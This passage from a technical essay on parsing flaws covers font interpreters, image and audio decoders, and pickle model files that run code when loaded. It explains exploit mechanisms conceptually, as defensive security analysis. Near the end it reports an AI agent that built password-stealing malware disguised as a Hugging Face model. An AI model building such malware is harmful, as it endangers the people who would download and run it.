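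In the second attack, Windows would not let the sandboxed process load a font from disk, and the documented function for loading one from memory did not accept Type 1 fonts, which consist of two files. Jurczyk found an undocumented system call that could load them from memory. The ATMFD driver caught most errors in its own code and kept running, so the exploit could end by deliberately causing an error without crashing Windows. The same error handling may have hidden other flaws from researchers who tested the driver by looking for crashes.

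64-bit Windows escaped the BLEND flaw by luck. One of the checks before blending multiplied *n* by the number of designs and used the result to calculate an address. The 64-bit code treated that result as an unsigned 32-bit number, so a small negative number became about four billion. This put the address far beyond the stack, so the check rejected the font. On a 32-bit system, the same calculation wrapped round to an address just below the stack, and the font passed the check.

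For 64-bit Windows, Jurczyk used another leftover from Multiple Master fonts. The driver stored three items, numbered 0 to 2, but its check rejected only numbers above 3. Item 3 was memory the driver had never filled in, so an attacker who had arranged its contents beforehand could read and write anywhere in the kernel.

A sandbox gives much less protection if the program inside it and the system outside it contain copies of the same code.

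### Four engines with one ancestor

Adobe and Microsoft worked closely together on fonts in the 1990s, and versions of Adobe's original charstring interpreter ended up in at least four pieces of software. Adobe used one in Reader and supplied another for the Windows kernel. Microsoft used others in DirectWrite, which draws text for browsers, and in Windows Presentation Foundation (WPF), which draws the windows of some desktop programs. Jurczyk's *Results of my recent PostScript Charstring security research unveiled* (2015) lists eight flaws and the interpreters each one affected.

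| Flaw | Windows kernel | Adobe Reader | DirectWrite | WPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charstring can run without limit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reading outside the charstring | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Access just outside the operand stack | Yes | No | No | No |
| Old memory contents visible through the transient array | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading and writing anywhere through "load" and "store" | Yes | No | No | No |
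| Overflow while processing certain hints | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Integer overflow in another Multiple Master instruction | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| BLEND | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All eight flaws were in the kernel's engine, and five of them also affected at least one other engine. The kernel driver supported every instruction that had ever been in either specification, including experimental and withdrawn ones. Its interpreter was a single function of more than 20 kilobytes of machine code, five times the size of the driver's next largest function.

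The copies had come to differ because different teams had maintained them for years. This limits how far one flaw spreads, but when one company fixes its copy, attackers can compare the two programs to see which fixes the other lacks. Jurczyk (2021) wrote that attackers could have found a later flaw in ATMFD this way, since Adobe had corrected it in its own version several years earlier, though he thought other explanations were more likely.

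Not every repeated mistake came from shared code. According to Jurczyk (2015), the flaw that affected all four engines was also in Oracle's Java, whose programmers had written their font code separately.

### Fuzzing the kernel's fonts

Reading one interpreter closely revealed the eight charstring flaws, but reading all the font code in Windows that closely was impractical. In May 2015 Project Zero began fuzzing that code, which means automatically feeding it large numbers of altered files and recording the crashes. Jurczyk estimated that researchers had found more than 90% of known font bugs by fuzzing.

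The fuzzer changed bits and bytes in legitimate fonts and had Windows 7 load the results. Jurczyk later added a generator that wrote new TrueType programs. He ran the fuzzer in three rounds, waiting for Microsoft to patch the flaws from each round before starting the next, so that the most frequent crashes would not hide rarer ones. He found 11 flaws in the first round, two in the second and three in the third. Most of the 16 would have let an attacker escape a sandbox or gain higher privileges, and nearly all were also in newer versions of Windows.

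Other people already knew about two of the flaws. One involved a table in the font file, which also contained a count of the table's entries. The driver reserved 8 bytes plus 32 for each entry, then copied the first entry without checking that there was one. If the count was zero, the copy ran 32 bytes past the end of the reserved memory. Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, had a finished exploit for this flaw. The exploit became public when someone leaked the company's files in July 2015.

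Competitors at the hacking contest Pwn2Own had used the other flaw that March. It was in IUP, a TrueType instruction that smooths out the points a hinting program hasn't moved. According to Apple's description, applying IUP to "zone 0", a set of temporary points, is an error. Windows didn't check for this, so a font could trigger the flaw with three instructions.

These were also the two easiest flaws to find. Changing one bit in an ordinary font was often enough to trigger the IUP flaw, and zeroing two bytes triggered the other. The overlap is good evidence that fuzzing removes flaws attackers use. It is weaker evidence that the remaining code was safe, because a fuzzer finds only the flaws its altered files can reach. The ATMFD flaw that Jurczyk analysed in 2021 was in the code for the text parts of Type 1 fonts, which researchers had largely overlooked.

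### Operation Triangulation

Fonts were also part of Operation Triangulation, one of the most elaborate known attacks on iPhones. In December 2023, Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) described this zero-click attack on the phones of researchers at Kaspersky, where all three worked. It used four zero-days and was designed for iOS versions up to 16.2.

The attack began with an iMessage attachment, which the phone processed without showing the owner anything. The attachment exploited CVE-2023-41990, a flaw in ADJUST, an undocumented TrueType instruction that only Apple's software supported. ADJUST had been in the interpreter since the early 1990s, and Apple fixed the flaw by removing the instruction.

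The attackers first got in through the font. They then used the kind of Apple query expressions that FORCEDENTRY had used, followed by about 11,000 lines of JavaScript, and attacked the kernel through an integer overflow in how it assigned memory. A filter that accepted only documented TrueType instructions would probably have stopped the font. But Apple would have had to examine a great many fonts to know in advance that no legitimate one used ADJUST.

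### Moving, filtering and retiring font code

Windows 10, released in 2015, moved font drawing out of the kernel into a separate process with few privileges, so a font flaw alone no longer gives an attacker control of the whole computer. Older versions of Windows did not get this protection.

The problem was more urgent for browsers, because a web page can make them download a font without asking the user. Chrome runs web fonts through a filter, the OpenType Sanitizer, before other code uses them, much as Blitzableiter did for Flash. Such a filter can reject tables with impossible sizes or positions, but it can't always determine what a hinting program will do.

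Software makers have been phasing out Type 1 fonts for years. Microsoft stopped including ATMFD in Windows 10 in 2017, and Adobe ended support for using Type 1 fonts in new documents in January 2023. Adobe's programs still display the Type 1 fonts in existing PDFs, because millions of old documents would otherwise look wrong. Phasing out the format therefore reduces the number of new files that need it, but much of the old parsing code remains in use.

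### Rewriting the interpreters

Google and Apple have both replaced font code with versions in memory-safe languages. Chrome used FreeType as its main font library on Android, ChromeOS and Linux. *Memory safety for web fonts* (Röttsches, Sheeter and Brokaw, 2025) estimated that keeping up with the flaws that fuzzing found in FreeType took at least a quarter of one engineer's time. Some flaws still reached users. Fonts are hard to fuzz because their tables depend on one another, so most random changes produce a file that the software rejects early. One serious FreeType flaw took more than ten months of fuzzing to find.

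Chrome's replacement is Skrifa, part of a family of Rust font libraries called Fontations. In October 2024, *Upcoming roll-out plans for the Rust-based secure font stack in Blink* (Röttsches, 2024) announced a trial covering half the users of a test version of Chrome. OSnews' *Memory safety for web fonts in Chrome* reported that Skrifa was in use on Linux, Android and ChromeOS by spring 2025. Under *Intent to Ship*, a later proposal to support a newer kind of variable font, Chrome sends every web font that uses the feature to Fontations, because Chrome's developers consider it safer than the operating systems' own font code.

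Between June 2024 and March 2025, fuzzing found 39 bugs in the new code, and Röttsches and colleagues judged that none was a security risk. Nine months is a short time, given that one font flaw took ten months to appear. Rust's memory safety is a stronger reason to trust the code, although Skrifa's developers needed one operation that Rust cannot check, turning raw bytes into structured data. They left it to a separate library that many other projects use and test.

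Apple rewrote its TrueType hinting interpreter in Swift for its autumn 2025 releases. Perry, who works on Apple's security team, says the new interpreter had to produce exactly the same pixels as the old C version, because a small change in hinting can visibly alter a page. Apple reduced 10 million PDFs to 4,200 that exercised the same parts of the code. These contained 25,572 fonts with 27 million letters and symbols. Apple drew each letter and symbol in four ways with both interpreters and compared the images.

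The Swift version is on average 13% faster, and nobody had reported a bug in it when Perry wrote about it. Speed was a main reason for writing font code in C and putting it in the kernel, so this result weakens the case for keeping the old interpreters. Fonts still contain programs, which can make a memory-safe interpreter waste time or draw the wrong shape, but a flaw like the one in BLEND would normally cause an error instead of giving the font access to return addresses.

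### Font flaws in 2025 and 2026

Much other software still uses FreeType. In March 2025 Meta disclosed CVE-2025-27363, a flaw in older versions of FreeType that attackers may already have been exploiting. FreeType converted a negative number in a font to a huge unsigned one, then added a small amount to it. The total wrapped round to a small number, so FreeType reserved too little memory.

The flaw was in the code for variable fonts, which designers use widely on the web. These fonts revive the idea behind Multiple Masters by letting one file cover a range of weights and widths, and a newer version of the charstring format brought back a "blend" instruction. In March 2026 FreeType fixed another integer overflow in its variable-font code, which could make it read outside a block of memory, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Announcing FreeType 2.14.2, fixes CVE-2026-23865*.

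Three months later Project Zero published four more FreeType flaws, all found by Jurczyk and summarised in *Project Zero discloses 4 bugs in FreeType* (Coopersmith, 2026). Two were in the TrueType interpreter, and one of those was in IUP, the instruction Windows had mishandled 11 years earlier, although the mistake was different. FreeType used a signed 16-bit number to count a letter's contours, the closed curves that make up its outline (the letter "i" has two). A letter in a malicious font could have more than 32,767, which made the counter wrap round, so FreeType either looped forever or read memory outside the letter's data. A similar counter in the variable-font code could make FreeType write outside the memory it had reserved, which is more serious.

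Font formats also keep growing. OpenNET's *Релиз шрифтового движка FreeType 2.15* (2026) reports that the October release of FreeType fixed three flaws and added support for a new edition of the international font standard. The new edition allows more than 65,536 glyphs in one font and adds new kinds of table. Röttsches and colleagues had found that new features consistently brought new bugs to FreeType, even when its programmers wrote the code defensively.

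Old formats also remain a risk. In November 2026 the security firm pwn.ai published an attack on Ghostscript, a program that many servers use to convert PDFs and PostScript files. Yibelo (2026), in *How We Hacked the Pipes*, traces the flaw, CVE-2026-125396, to the part of Ghostscript that loads Type 1 fonts. The program kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. A malicious document could exploit this to turn off the checks that stop documents from running commands, and it only had to change the right piece of data, as in the isAdmin example.

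The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026) reports that researchers ran commands on servers through about ten common applications. Many of these applications never call Ghostscript themselves. They use an image library to make thumbnails, and the library recognises PostScript from the file's contents and passes it to Ghostscript, even if the filename ends in .png. In the webmail program Roundcube, opening a message was enough to trigger the attack.

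Ghostscript's developer, Artifex, had fixed the flaw on 8 September, and nobody has reported a real attack. Ken Sharp, who handled the fix, described the faulty step as "an ancient piece of code" that was well known to be a weakness but hard to remove. In mid-November, Debian still listed the version in Debian 12 as vulnerable. Updating the operating system also does not update copies of Ghostscript packaged inside applications, so some servers may keep using the old font loader after their administrators think they have replaced it.

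## Images, audio and video

Most image, audio and video formats don't support scripts or the small programs that fonts contain, so an attacker normally needs a parser flaw to run code through them. Windows Metafile (WMF), a Microsoft image format from the early days of Windows, was an exception.

### The Windows Metafile flaw

A WMF picture is a list of calls to Windows' drawing functions, and Windows displays the picture by making those calls in order. The list could also contain printer commands. One documented command, SetAbortProc, sets the routine that Windows calls during printing to check whether the user has cancelled the job. An ordinary program supplies the address of one of its own routines. When the command came from a WMF picture, Windows treated the bytes stored with it as the routine and ran them. A picture could therefore carry machine instructions that ran without any memory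 corruption.

Attackers were installing malicious programs this way by 15 December 2005, according to *Technical Analysis of MS06-001* (stephanc, 2006). Microsoft learned of the attacks 12 days later, as it recounts in *Vulnerability in Graphics Rendering Engine Could Allow Remote Code Execution*. Victims only had to visit a web page, because Internet Explorer could open the picture in a Windows viewer automatically. CERT/CC warned that Google Desktop Search could also trigger the flaw when it indexed a malicious picture on a user's computer, so the user didn't have to open anything.

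The security writer Steve Gibson suspected that Microsoft had planted the SetAbortProc command in Windows metafile (WMF) images as a backdoor. Microsoft's *Russinovich and the WMF Flaw (MS06-001)* (2006) pointed out that Mark Russinovich, an expert on Windows internals, had analysed the code and disagreed. The command more likely survived from a time when metafiles came from the user's own programs. Microsoft's January 2006 update could disable it outright in WMF images because few if any real pictures needed it.

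### Stagefright

In July 2015 Joshua Drake, of the mobile security company Zimperium, announced a set of flaws in Stagefright, Android's media library. An attacker could trigger them with a video in a multimedia text message.

An MP4 video consists of blocks, each beginning with its size and a four-letter type. Some hold compressed pictures and sound, and others hold tables the player needs, such as the one that lists how long each frame stays on the screen. That table begins with a count of its entries, which take 8 bytes each. Stagefright multiplied the count by 8 to calculate how much memory to reserve. A count of 536,870,913 gives 4,294,967,304 bytes, or 2³² + 8. Stored as a 32-bit number, the result becomes 8, which is enough memory for only one entry.

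Android's programmers had already tried to prevent this by storing the result in a 64-bit number and rejecting it if it was too large for the phone's memory. But the phone still did the multiplication in 32 bits and widened the result afterwards, so the number had wrapped before the check. Drake's correction made the phone multiply in 64 bits.

The first fix for another of the flaws failed in a similar way. Stagefright collected subtitle text from several blocks, adding each block's size to a running total. Google added a check, but MP4 allows 64-bit block sizes, and a large enough size made the subtraction in the check wrap round too. Researchers at Exodus noticed within days, and Google had to issue a second fix.

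The flaws were zero-click on many phones because Hangouts, then a common app for text messages, processed videos on arrival so they would be ready to watch. The attacker needed only the victim's phone number. In other messaging apps, the user had to open the message, though not play the video.

Zimperium estimated that 95% of Android devices, about 950 million, were vulnerable. That figure counts devices with the flawed code, but taking one over was harder than it might seem. Mark Brand of Project Zero wrote an exploit for one phone, and it had to guess which of 256 positions in memory a library occupied. The media process restarted about five seconds after each crash, so a web page could keep trying, with roughly a 5% chance of success each minute. In 2017 Android's head of security, Adrian Ludwig, said that Google still had no confirmed case of anyone using Stagefright in a real attack.

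### How Android separated its media software

In 2015 one Android process, mediaserver, parsed video files, decoded them, played sound and controlled the camera. An attacker who took over the MP4 parser could therefore also record through the camera and microphone. Android 7, released in 2016, moved MP4 parsing into a process without access to the camera, microphone or network, and left decoding, sound and the camera to other processes.

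Google started monthly security updates for Android in August 2015, largely in response to the flaws in Stagefright. It also began to compile Stagefright with a check that stops the program when a calculation overflows, so an attack on the frame table would only crash the parser. In 2019, Android 10 moved the software decoders into a stricter sandbox and let Google update them without waiting for phone makers.

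### Huffman tables and the WebP flaw

WebP is an image format that Google developed for the web, and most software reads it with Google's own library, libwebp. On 6 September 2023 Apple's security team told Google about a flaw in the library, CVE-2023-4863, that attackers were already exploiting. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* argued that it was probably the image flaw behind BLASTPASS, the iMessage attack that used boarding-pass attachments. Project Zero later analysed the attack and agreed.

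The flaw was in WebP's lossless mode, which uses Huffman coding to give common values short codes and rare values longer ones. If an image has four colours and half its pixels are white, the codes could be 0 for white and 10, 110 and 111 for the others. No code is the beginning of another, so a decoder can always tell where one ends. A WebP file stores only the lengths of the codes, here 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the decoder reconstructs the codes from them.

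Not every list of lengths makes a valid code. A code of length 1 uses up half of all possible bit patterns, one of length 2 a quarter, and so on. The shares must add up to exactly 1, as they do here:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1

If the sum is smaller, some bit patterns stand for nothing. If it is larger, codes collide.

Reading codes one bit at a time is slow, so libwebp looks up the next eight bits in a table of 256 entries. The code for white, 0, fills 128 of them, because the seven bits after the 0 can be anything. Codes in WebP can be up to 15 bits long, and for those longer than eight the decoder also uses second-level tables, whose size depends on the code lengths in the file.

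Each WebP image needs five sets of tables, for different kinds of value. Google's programmers had worked out the largest size each set could reach with a valid code, apparently by adapting a program by Mark Adler, a co-author of the zlib compression library. For the simplest kind of lossless image, the limits are 654, 630, 630, 630 and 410 entries. The total is 2,954 entries of four bytes each, so libwebp reserved 11,816 bytes.

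These limits were correct for every valid code. But libwebp filled in a table as it worked through the lengths, and checked only at the end whether they formed a valid code. An attacker could supply four valid sets of lengths that filled their tables completely, followed by an invalid fifth set. The fifth described a lopsided code with branches that led to no value, which pushed the decoder's writing position further than any valid code could. By the time the check rejected the set, the decoder had written past the end of the block. Isosceles found sets that made it write as far as 400 bytes past the end.

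LangSec researchers see this danger in acting on input before checking all of it. The compression format Brotli has similar code, but according to Suiche's *Researching BLASTPASS*, it was safe because its decoder checks the shape of the Huffman code before building the table. Google's fix had much the same effect, because it first goes through the lengths without writing anything and rejects an invalid set at that stage. Isosceles thought the fix worked "almost by accident", since it was apparently meant to reserve a larger block of memory when necessary.

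*CVE-2023-5129*, a duplicate entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, says instead that the precomputed sizes left out the second-level tables. This seems wrong, because the smallest limit, 410, is well above the 256 entries of a first-level table, and Isosceles found no valid code that exceeded the limits.

### Why years of fuzzing missed it

OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, had tested libwebp for years, and its public coverage records show extensive testing of the lossless decoder. But coverage measures only whether a line of code has run, and the faulty lines run correctly for almost any image. To trigger the flaw, a fuzzer would have to produce four valid codes of the largest possible size and then one particular kind of invalid code. If a single bit is wrong along the way, the decoder reports an error and stops. A fuzzer that changes bits at random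 gets no feedback that it is getting closer.

After the WebP flaw was fixed, Google released a new fuzzer just for the Huffman code. Isosceles ran it for a while without finding the flaw, and suspects that whoever discovered it did so by patiently reading the code. An earlier flaw in FreeType had also survived heavy fuzzing before attackers used it, because the fuzzers never called the library in the way that exposed it. Better test programs would have caught that flaw.

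### One library in many products

The flaw that Google announced as a problem in Chrome also affected much other software, as Geiger and Lesiński (2023) explained in *Uncovering the Hidden WebP vulnerability*. Nobody has a reliable count of the affected products, but they included Firefox and Android's image decoder, which also used libwebp. Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp could pass a malicious picture to Android's decoder. Many desktop programs, including Slack and Discord, contain their own copy of Chrome's engine and needed separate updates.

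Programs written in memory-safe languages could also have the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) is an advisory for a Rust package that decodes WebP images by calling libwebp, a C library. Rust's checks cover the package's own code but not libwebp.

### The camera-format attacks of 2025

Digital Negative (DNG) is Adobe's format for raw photographs, which hold a camera sensor's data before processing. A DNG file can list operations for the software that opens it to perform, such as brightening corners that the lens darkened. Adobe's specification defines 14 operations, including adding a number to every pixel in a column and replacing values according to a table in the file. An ordinary photograph uses only a few of them.

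Between July 2024 and February 2025, people uploaded six strange DNG files to VirusTotal, most with names that WhatsApp gives to images. Project Zero (2025) analysed one that was 16 pixels wide and contained thousands of operations. It exploited CVE-2025-21042, a flaw in a Samsung image library made by Quramsoft.

A colour picture has three layers, for red, green and blue, which the library numbers 0 to 2. The malicious file contained an instruction to add a number to layer 5,125, and the library didn't check whether that layer existed. It calculated where to stop by adding the wrong numbers and got 5,126, so the operation ran once. This changed memory far outside the picture, at a location and by an amount that the attacker chose.

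The attackers used this to enlarge the picture's recorded dimensions, which made DNG's ordinary operations also work on memory outside the picture. They could then use the replacement tables to convert addresses found in memory into the ones they needed, which defeated address randomisation without a script. FORCEDENTRY had used JBIG2's drawing commands in the same way, and Project Zero likewise describes the DNG decoder as a weird machine.

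The malicious code ran in a Samsung service that scans the phone's pictures to support AI features, and it installed spyware hidden in the same file. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, named the spyware LANDFALL. It could record through the microphone, track the phone's location and copy photos and contacts. The uploads suggest targets in Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco. Unit 42 could not say who made the spyware, though the servers it used resembled those of Stealth Falcon, a hacking group active in the Middle East.

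Unit 42 thinks the attack may have been zero-click. Project Zero is more doubtful, because WhatsApp isn't meant to download pictures from strangers automatically, so the victim may have had to tap the picture first. Samsung received a report of the flaw in September 2024 but did not fix it until April 2025. In September 2025 it fixed another DNG flaw that attackers had been exploiting in the same library.

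Apple fixed a flaw in its own DNG decoder, CVE-2025-43300, on 20 August 2025. A DNG file can state the number of values per pixel in both its main description and the header of the compressed JPEG data inside it. According to the security company Quarkslab, if the description gave two and the JPEG header gave one, the decoder wrote twice as much data per row as it should have. Each number is valid on its own, so a recogniser would have had to compare them to reject the file. Apple's fix checks every write against the size of the memory block. Attackers combined the flaw with one in WhatsApp that made a phone fetch a file from an address they chose, so the victim didn't have to tap anything.

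Fuzzing should have been better at finding the Samsung and Apple flaws than the WebP flaw. Project Zero calls the Samsung flaw "quite shallow" and thinks fuzzing or reading the code could have found it, and Quarkslab strongly suspects that someone found the Apple flaw by fuzzing. Samsung also had an earlier warning from Jurczyk (2020), who fuzzed Qmage, another little-known image format on Samsung phones, recorded a huge number of different crashes, and built a zero-click attack that used a multimedia message.

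### The Dolby decoder

Google Messages now transcribes incoming voice messages before the user opens them. To do this, it may use any audio decoder on the phone, and on most Android phones that includes the Dolby Unified Decoder. Dolby's formats are mainly for films and television, and Android phones can't record in them, so a genuine voice message is very unlikely to use one.

Two Project Zero researchers reported an integer overflow in this decoder, CVE-2025-54957, in June 2025. Dolby audio can contain blocks of extra data, and the format doesn't limit a block's declared size (Project Zero, 2026). The decoder added a small amount to that size and checked whether the addition had wrapped. It then rounded the total up to a multiple of 8 without checking again, so a total among the seven largest 64-bit numbers wrapped to a small one.

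The copying stopped when the extra data ran out, so the attacker could choose exactly how many bytes to write past the reserved memory. Project Zero's exploit also had to guess one random value and worked about one time in 16. The decoder restarted about three seconds after each crash, so an attacker could keep trying with new messages. On an iPhone, the growing delays between restarts that Apple introduced in iOS 14 would have made the guessing much slower.

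Finding the flaw in the Dolby decoder took less than two days, after three weeks of preparation. Project Zero estimated that the exploit took eight person-weeks of work. The team doubts that fuzzing would have found the flaw, and as far as it knows, Google's fuzzing of Pixel phones did not cover the decoder.

Phone makers were slow to fix the flaw in the Dolby decoder. Samsung was the first, 139 days after the report to Dolby. Google fixed its Pixel phones 54 days later, when the flaw had been public for 82 days. Android had rated the flaw only moderate, because an attacker who took over the decoder would still be inside a sandbox. Google at first gave the same rating to a flaw that let an attacker escape from the sandbox. Each flaw seemed less urgent because an attacker would still have to get past another barrier, but together they gave an attacker control of the phone. Android has since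 changed its rules to rate flaws like the Dolby one as critical.

### How well sandboxes and compiler checks worked

Android's separation of media processes helped, but an attacker needed only one more flaw to get from the Dolby decoder to the rest of a Pixel 9. The decoder's process also lacked standard Android's filter on the requests it could make to the kernel. Project Zero estimated that this filter would have added at least a month to the attacker's work.

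Project Zero (2026) later repeated the attack on a Pixel 10 that had not received the Dolby fix. This phone lacked the driver that the team had used to escape the sandbox on the Pixel 9, but code in the sandbox could reach a new driver for the chip that speeds up video decoding. Two researchers found a serious flaw in the new driver after two hours of reading. A process could ask for access to the chip's control memory and, by requesting too large an area, also get access to the memory that held the kernel. Writing the exploit took less than a day. Media decoders often need fast access to hardware, and each driver they can reach gives an attacker another possible way out of the sandbox.

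Compiler checks have the strongest evidence in their favour. Apple and Android devices used the same Dolby decoder with the same mistake, but Apple's copy was compiled with an option that adds a size check before memory accesses. By January 2026, Project Zero had been unable to exploit the flaw on a Mac or an iPhone. Most phone makers receive the decoder from Dolby already compiled, so they can't turn on the option themselves.

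Project Zero believes memory tagging would probably have stopped the exploit for Samsung phones. Pixel phones have had the hardware for it since the Pixel 8, but it is turned on only for users who choose Android's Advanced Protection mode. Tagging would have done less against the Dolby flaw, because the decoder reserves one large block of memory and divides it up itself, and tagging can't detect a write from one part of the block into another.

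### Memory-safe decoders

In November 2025, Google reported that CrabbyAVIF, its Rust decoder for the newer image format AVIF, had nearly shipped with a memory error, CVE-2025-48530. The error was in code that used Rust's "unsafe" mode, which turns off some of the language's checks. Google fixed it before release, and Android's memory allocator would have turned an attack into a crash. It was the only potential memory-safety vulnerability Google had found in about five million lines of Rust in Android, compared with its figure of around 1,000 per million lines for C and C++. The comparison is not entirely fair, since much of the C and C++ is older and researchers have had longer to examine it, but age alone can't explain so large a difference.

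WhatsApp uses a memory-safe parser to protect decoders that it can't replace. After Stagefright, its programmers could not repair the media library on users' phones, so they made WhatsApp check that MP4 files followed the standard before passing them on. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has since rewritten the checking library in Rust. Like Chrome's filter for web fonts, this kind of check has limits. A similar filter for WebP would have to do much of a decoder's work to catch the malformed Huffman codes.

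### Rarely used formats

Project Zero recommends that Android stop using the Dolby decoder and other uncommon decoders on incoming messages. Users would lose almost nothing and would also be protected from undiscovered flaws. This is difficult because general-purpose libraries accept every format they know, as they did with FORCEDENTRY's fake GIFs. In March 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Apple macOS ImageIO SGI File Parsing Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* described an overflow in Apple's support for SGI images, a format from the graphics workstations of the 1980s and 1990s.

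Flaws continued to appear in the media software of both major phone systems through 2026. Apple's October updates fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities, including many in its image and audio code, according to The Hacker News' *Apple Backports Fix for Exploited CoreGraphics Flaw to Older iPhones and iPads* (2026). The same updates brought older phones a fix for CVE-2026-86950, a flaw in Apple's graphics code that may have been used in a targeted attack. Suiche classes the flaw under TrueType and PDF, which suggests the malicious file was a document with a crafted font.

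On 1 December Google disclosed CVE-2026-59024, a flaw in Android's decoder for MPEG-2, the video format of DVDs. The flaw could let a remote attacker run code without any action by the user, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026). CISA rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. Google had no reports of attacks, and it isn't publicly known how an attacker would get a video to the decoder.

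High severity scores can overstate how easy an attack is. Microsoft rated CVE-2025-50165, a flaw in how Windows handles JPEG pictures, as critical but thought exploitation less likely. ESET, a security company, reproduced the crash with a JPEG that used 12 or 16 bits per colour value instead of the usual eight, but concluded that a working attack would be harder than the description suggested.

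## Pickle and other model files that run code when loaded

Many people have shared AI models in pickle, a Python format for saving objects, which are the bundles of data and settings that a Python program works with. A pickle file is always a program, which Python runs to rebuild the saved object.

### A small stack machine

Slaviero, in *Sour Pickles* (2011), describes the machine that runs these programs. An engine reads one instruction at a time. It works on a stack, much as a font's charstring does, and it can also keep values in numbered slots, called the memo, for later use. The Python documentation's *pickletools* page lists the instructions that rebuild the pair (1, 2). The whole program takes up 10 bytes:

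| Instruction | Stack afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 3 | Empty | States which version of pickle the file uses |
| BININT1 1 | 1 | Puts the number 1 on the stack |
| BININT1 2 | 1, 2 | Puts the number 2 on top of it |
| TUPLE2 | (1, 2) | Replaces the top two items with a pair |
| BINPUT 0 | (1, 2) | Also records the pair in slot 0 of the memo |
| STOP | Empty | Ends the program and returns the pair |

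A pickle program builds larger objects the same way. *Never a dill moment* (2021), by the security company Trail of Bits, traces the building of a list that holds the number 1, the text "2" and a small dictionary. The program puts an empty list on the stack, then a marker, then the three items. Another instruction moves everything above the marker into the list.

The virtual machine that loads pickle files can be dangerous even though it can't do arithmetic, compare two values, repeat a step or choose between two paths, and a pickle can't rewrite its own instructions while it runs.

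### How loading becomes execution

Two instructions remove these limits. GLOBAL takes the name of a Python function or class, finds it in any module Python can reach, and puts it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back.

Pickle must be able to look up functions by name and call them to rebuild objects of types it has no built-in support for. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. The pickle contains the name of the library's function for reading such files and the name of the file. When someone loads the model, pickle's REDUCE instruction calls that function and the weights become part of the new object.

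But the machine doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with the model. A pickle can also name the Python function that runs text as code, or the one that passes a command to the operating system. Python code run this way can use loops and comparisons, which the pickle machine lacks. The attacker's code runs with all the permissions of the person loading the file, usually before the load has finished. Trail of Bits points out that a pickle can sometimes run code by importing a module without calling any function, because Python runs a module's code when it imports the module.

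Loading a stranger's pickle is therefore equivalent to running a stranger's program. Defences against memory corruption don't help, because the attack doesn't corrupt memory. JSON has nothing like GLOBAL or REDUCE, and according to the Python documentation, loading untrusted JSON does not in itself let an attacker run code.

Pickle is also harder to make safe than an Office document. Word can display a letter with its macros turned off, but a pickle file can't be loaded without running its program, because that program is the only description of the saved object.

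### Why researchers used it anyway

In 2011, Python's documentation already prominently warned: "Never unpickle data received from an untrusted or unauthenticated source". Slaviero had still come across applications whose developers didn't know about the problem, or didn't believe that anyone could alter their stored pickles. Earlier published attacks were simple examples. Slaviero's paper explained how to write reliable ones, and described how an attacker might send a malicious pickle directly, change one as it crossed a network, or overwrite one in a database or cache.

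Machine-learning researchers later adopted the format widely. In *What's with ML software and pickles?*, published on Made of Bugs, the engineer Nelson Elhage recalls feeling something close to disdain for this habit before working in the field. Elhage came to think that ignorance or laziness alone didn't explain it.

Elhage describes a researcher trying out new neural network designs. She has to send each design to a cluster of computers, save snapshots in case a machine fails, and reload the finished models for testing. If she defined her own file format, she would have to revise it whenever she had a new idea. Pickle saves the whole object in one step, including any unusual parts she has added. Old pickles often stop working when the code changes, but she throws most experiments away within weeks. Only she and her colleagues load the files, so the security risk is small.

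Elhage considers this "basically fine" inside a trusted team. It became a problem when researchers did the same with files they gave to strangers. PyTorch, the most popular library for building models, made pickle part of its standard way of saving them, even though most of these files need to store only numbers, text, lists and dictionaries. Google's machine-learning tools mostly used other formats, so pickle wasn't technically necessary. Elhage suspects that PyTorch became more popular than Google's tools because researchers found it easier to learn and modify.

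Trail of Bits raised the issue with PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021. The maintainers replied within two days that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from. Trail of Bits thought this was inadequate because many users have no background in security. Microsoft had tried much the same division of responsibility with macros.

### Code in other model formats

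Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, lets developers use a "Lambda layer" to insert a Python function between the standard layers of a network, for example to divide every pixel value by 255. Keras traditionally saved this function in the model file as compiled Python code, so an attacker could put a harmful function there, and it would run when the victim's software rebuilt or used the model. Kellas and colleagues list H5, an older Keras file format, among the formats that can run code during loading. Newer versions of Keras have a "safe mode", on by default, that blocks the loading of Lambda layers from files in the current Keras format.

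TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, can save a model as a graph of operations. Nearly all are mathematical, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, but some read and write files or communicate over a network. An attacker could build a graph that uses these to copy a user's data. This gives the attacker less freedom than pickle does, because the graph can only use operations that TensorFlow provides. The operations also usually run when someone uses the model, rather than when they load it. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks that used TensorFlow's format.

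A model's publisher can also supply Python code openly. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, stores each model in a repository, a folder that can hold weights, settings and programs. Its Transformers library can build the common types of model. For a new type, the repository can include the Python code that builds it, and a settings file named config.json specifies which code to use. The library is supposed to run this code only if the user changes an option called trust_remote_code from its default, "False", to "True".

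Attackers also distribute malicious code as model files. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model, uploaded to Hugging Face on 24 November 2026, that contained code for stealing passwords and keys instead of weights. According to the security company JFrog, an AI agent built it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's secrets on Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account uploaded another malicious model, and the site gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

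### The Hugging Face flaw disclosed in June 2026

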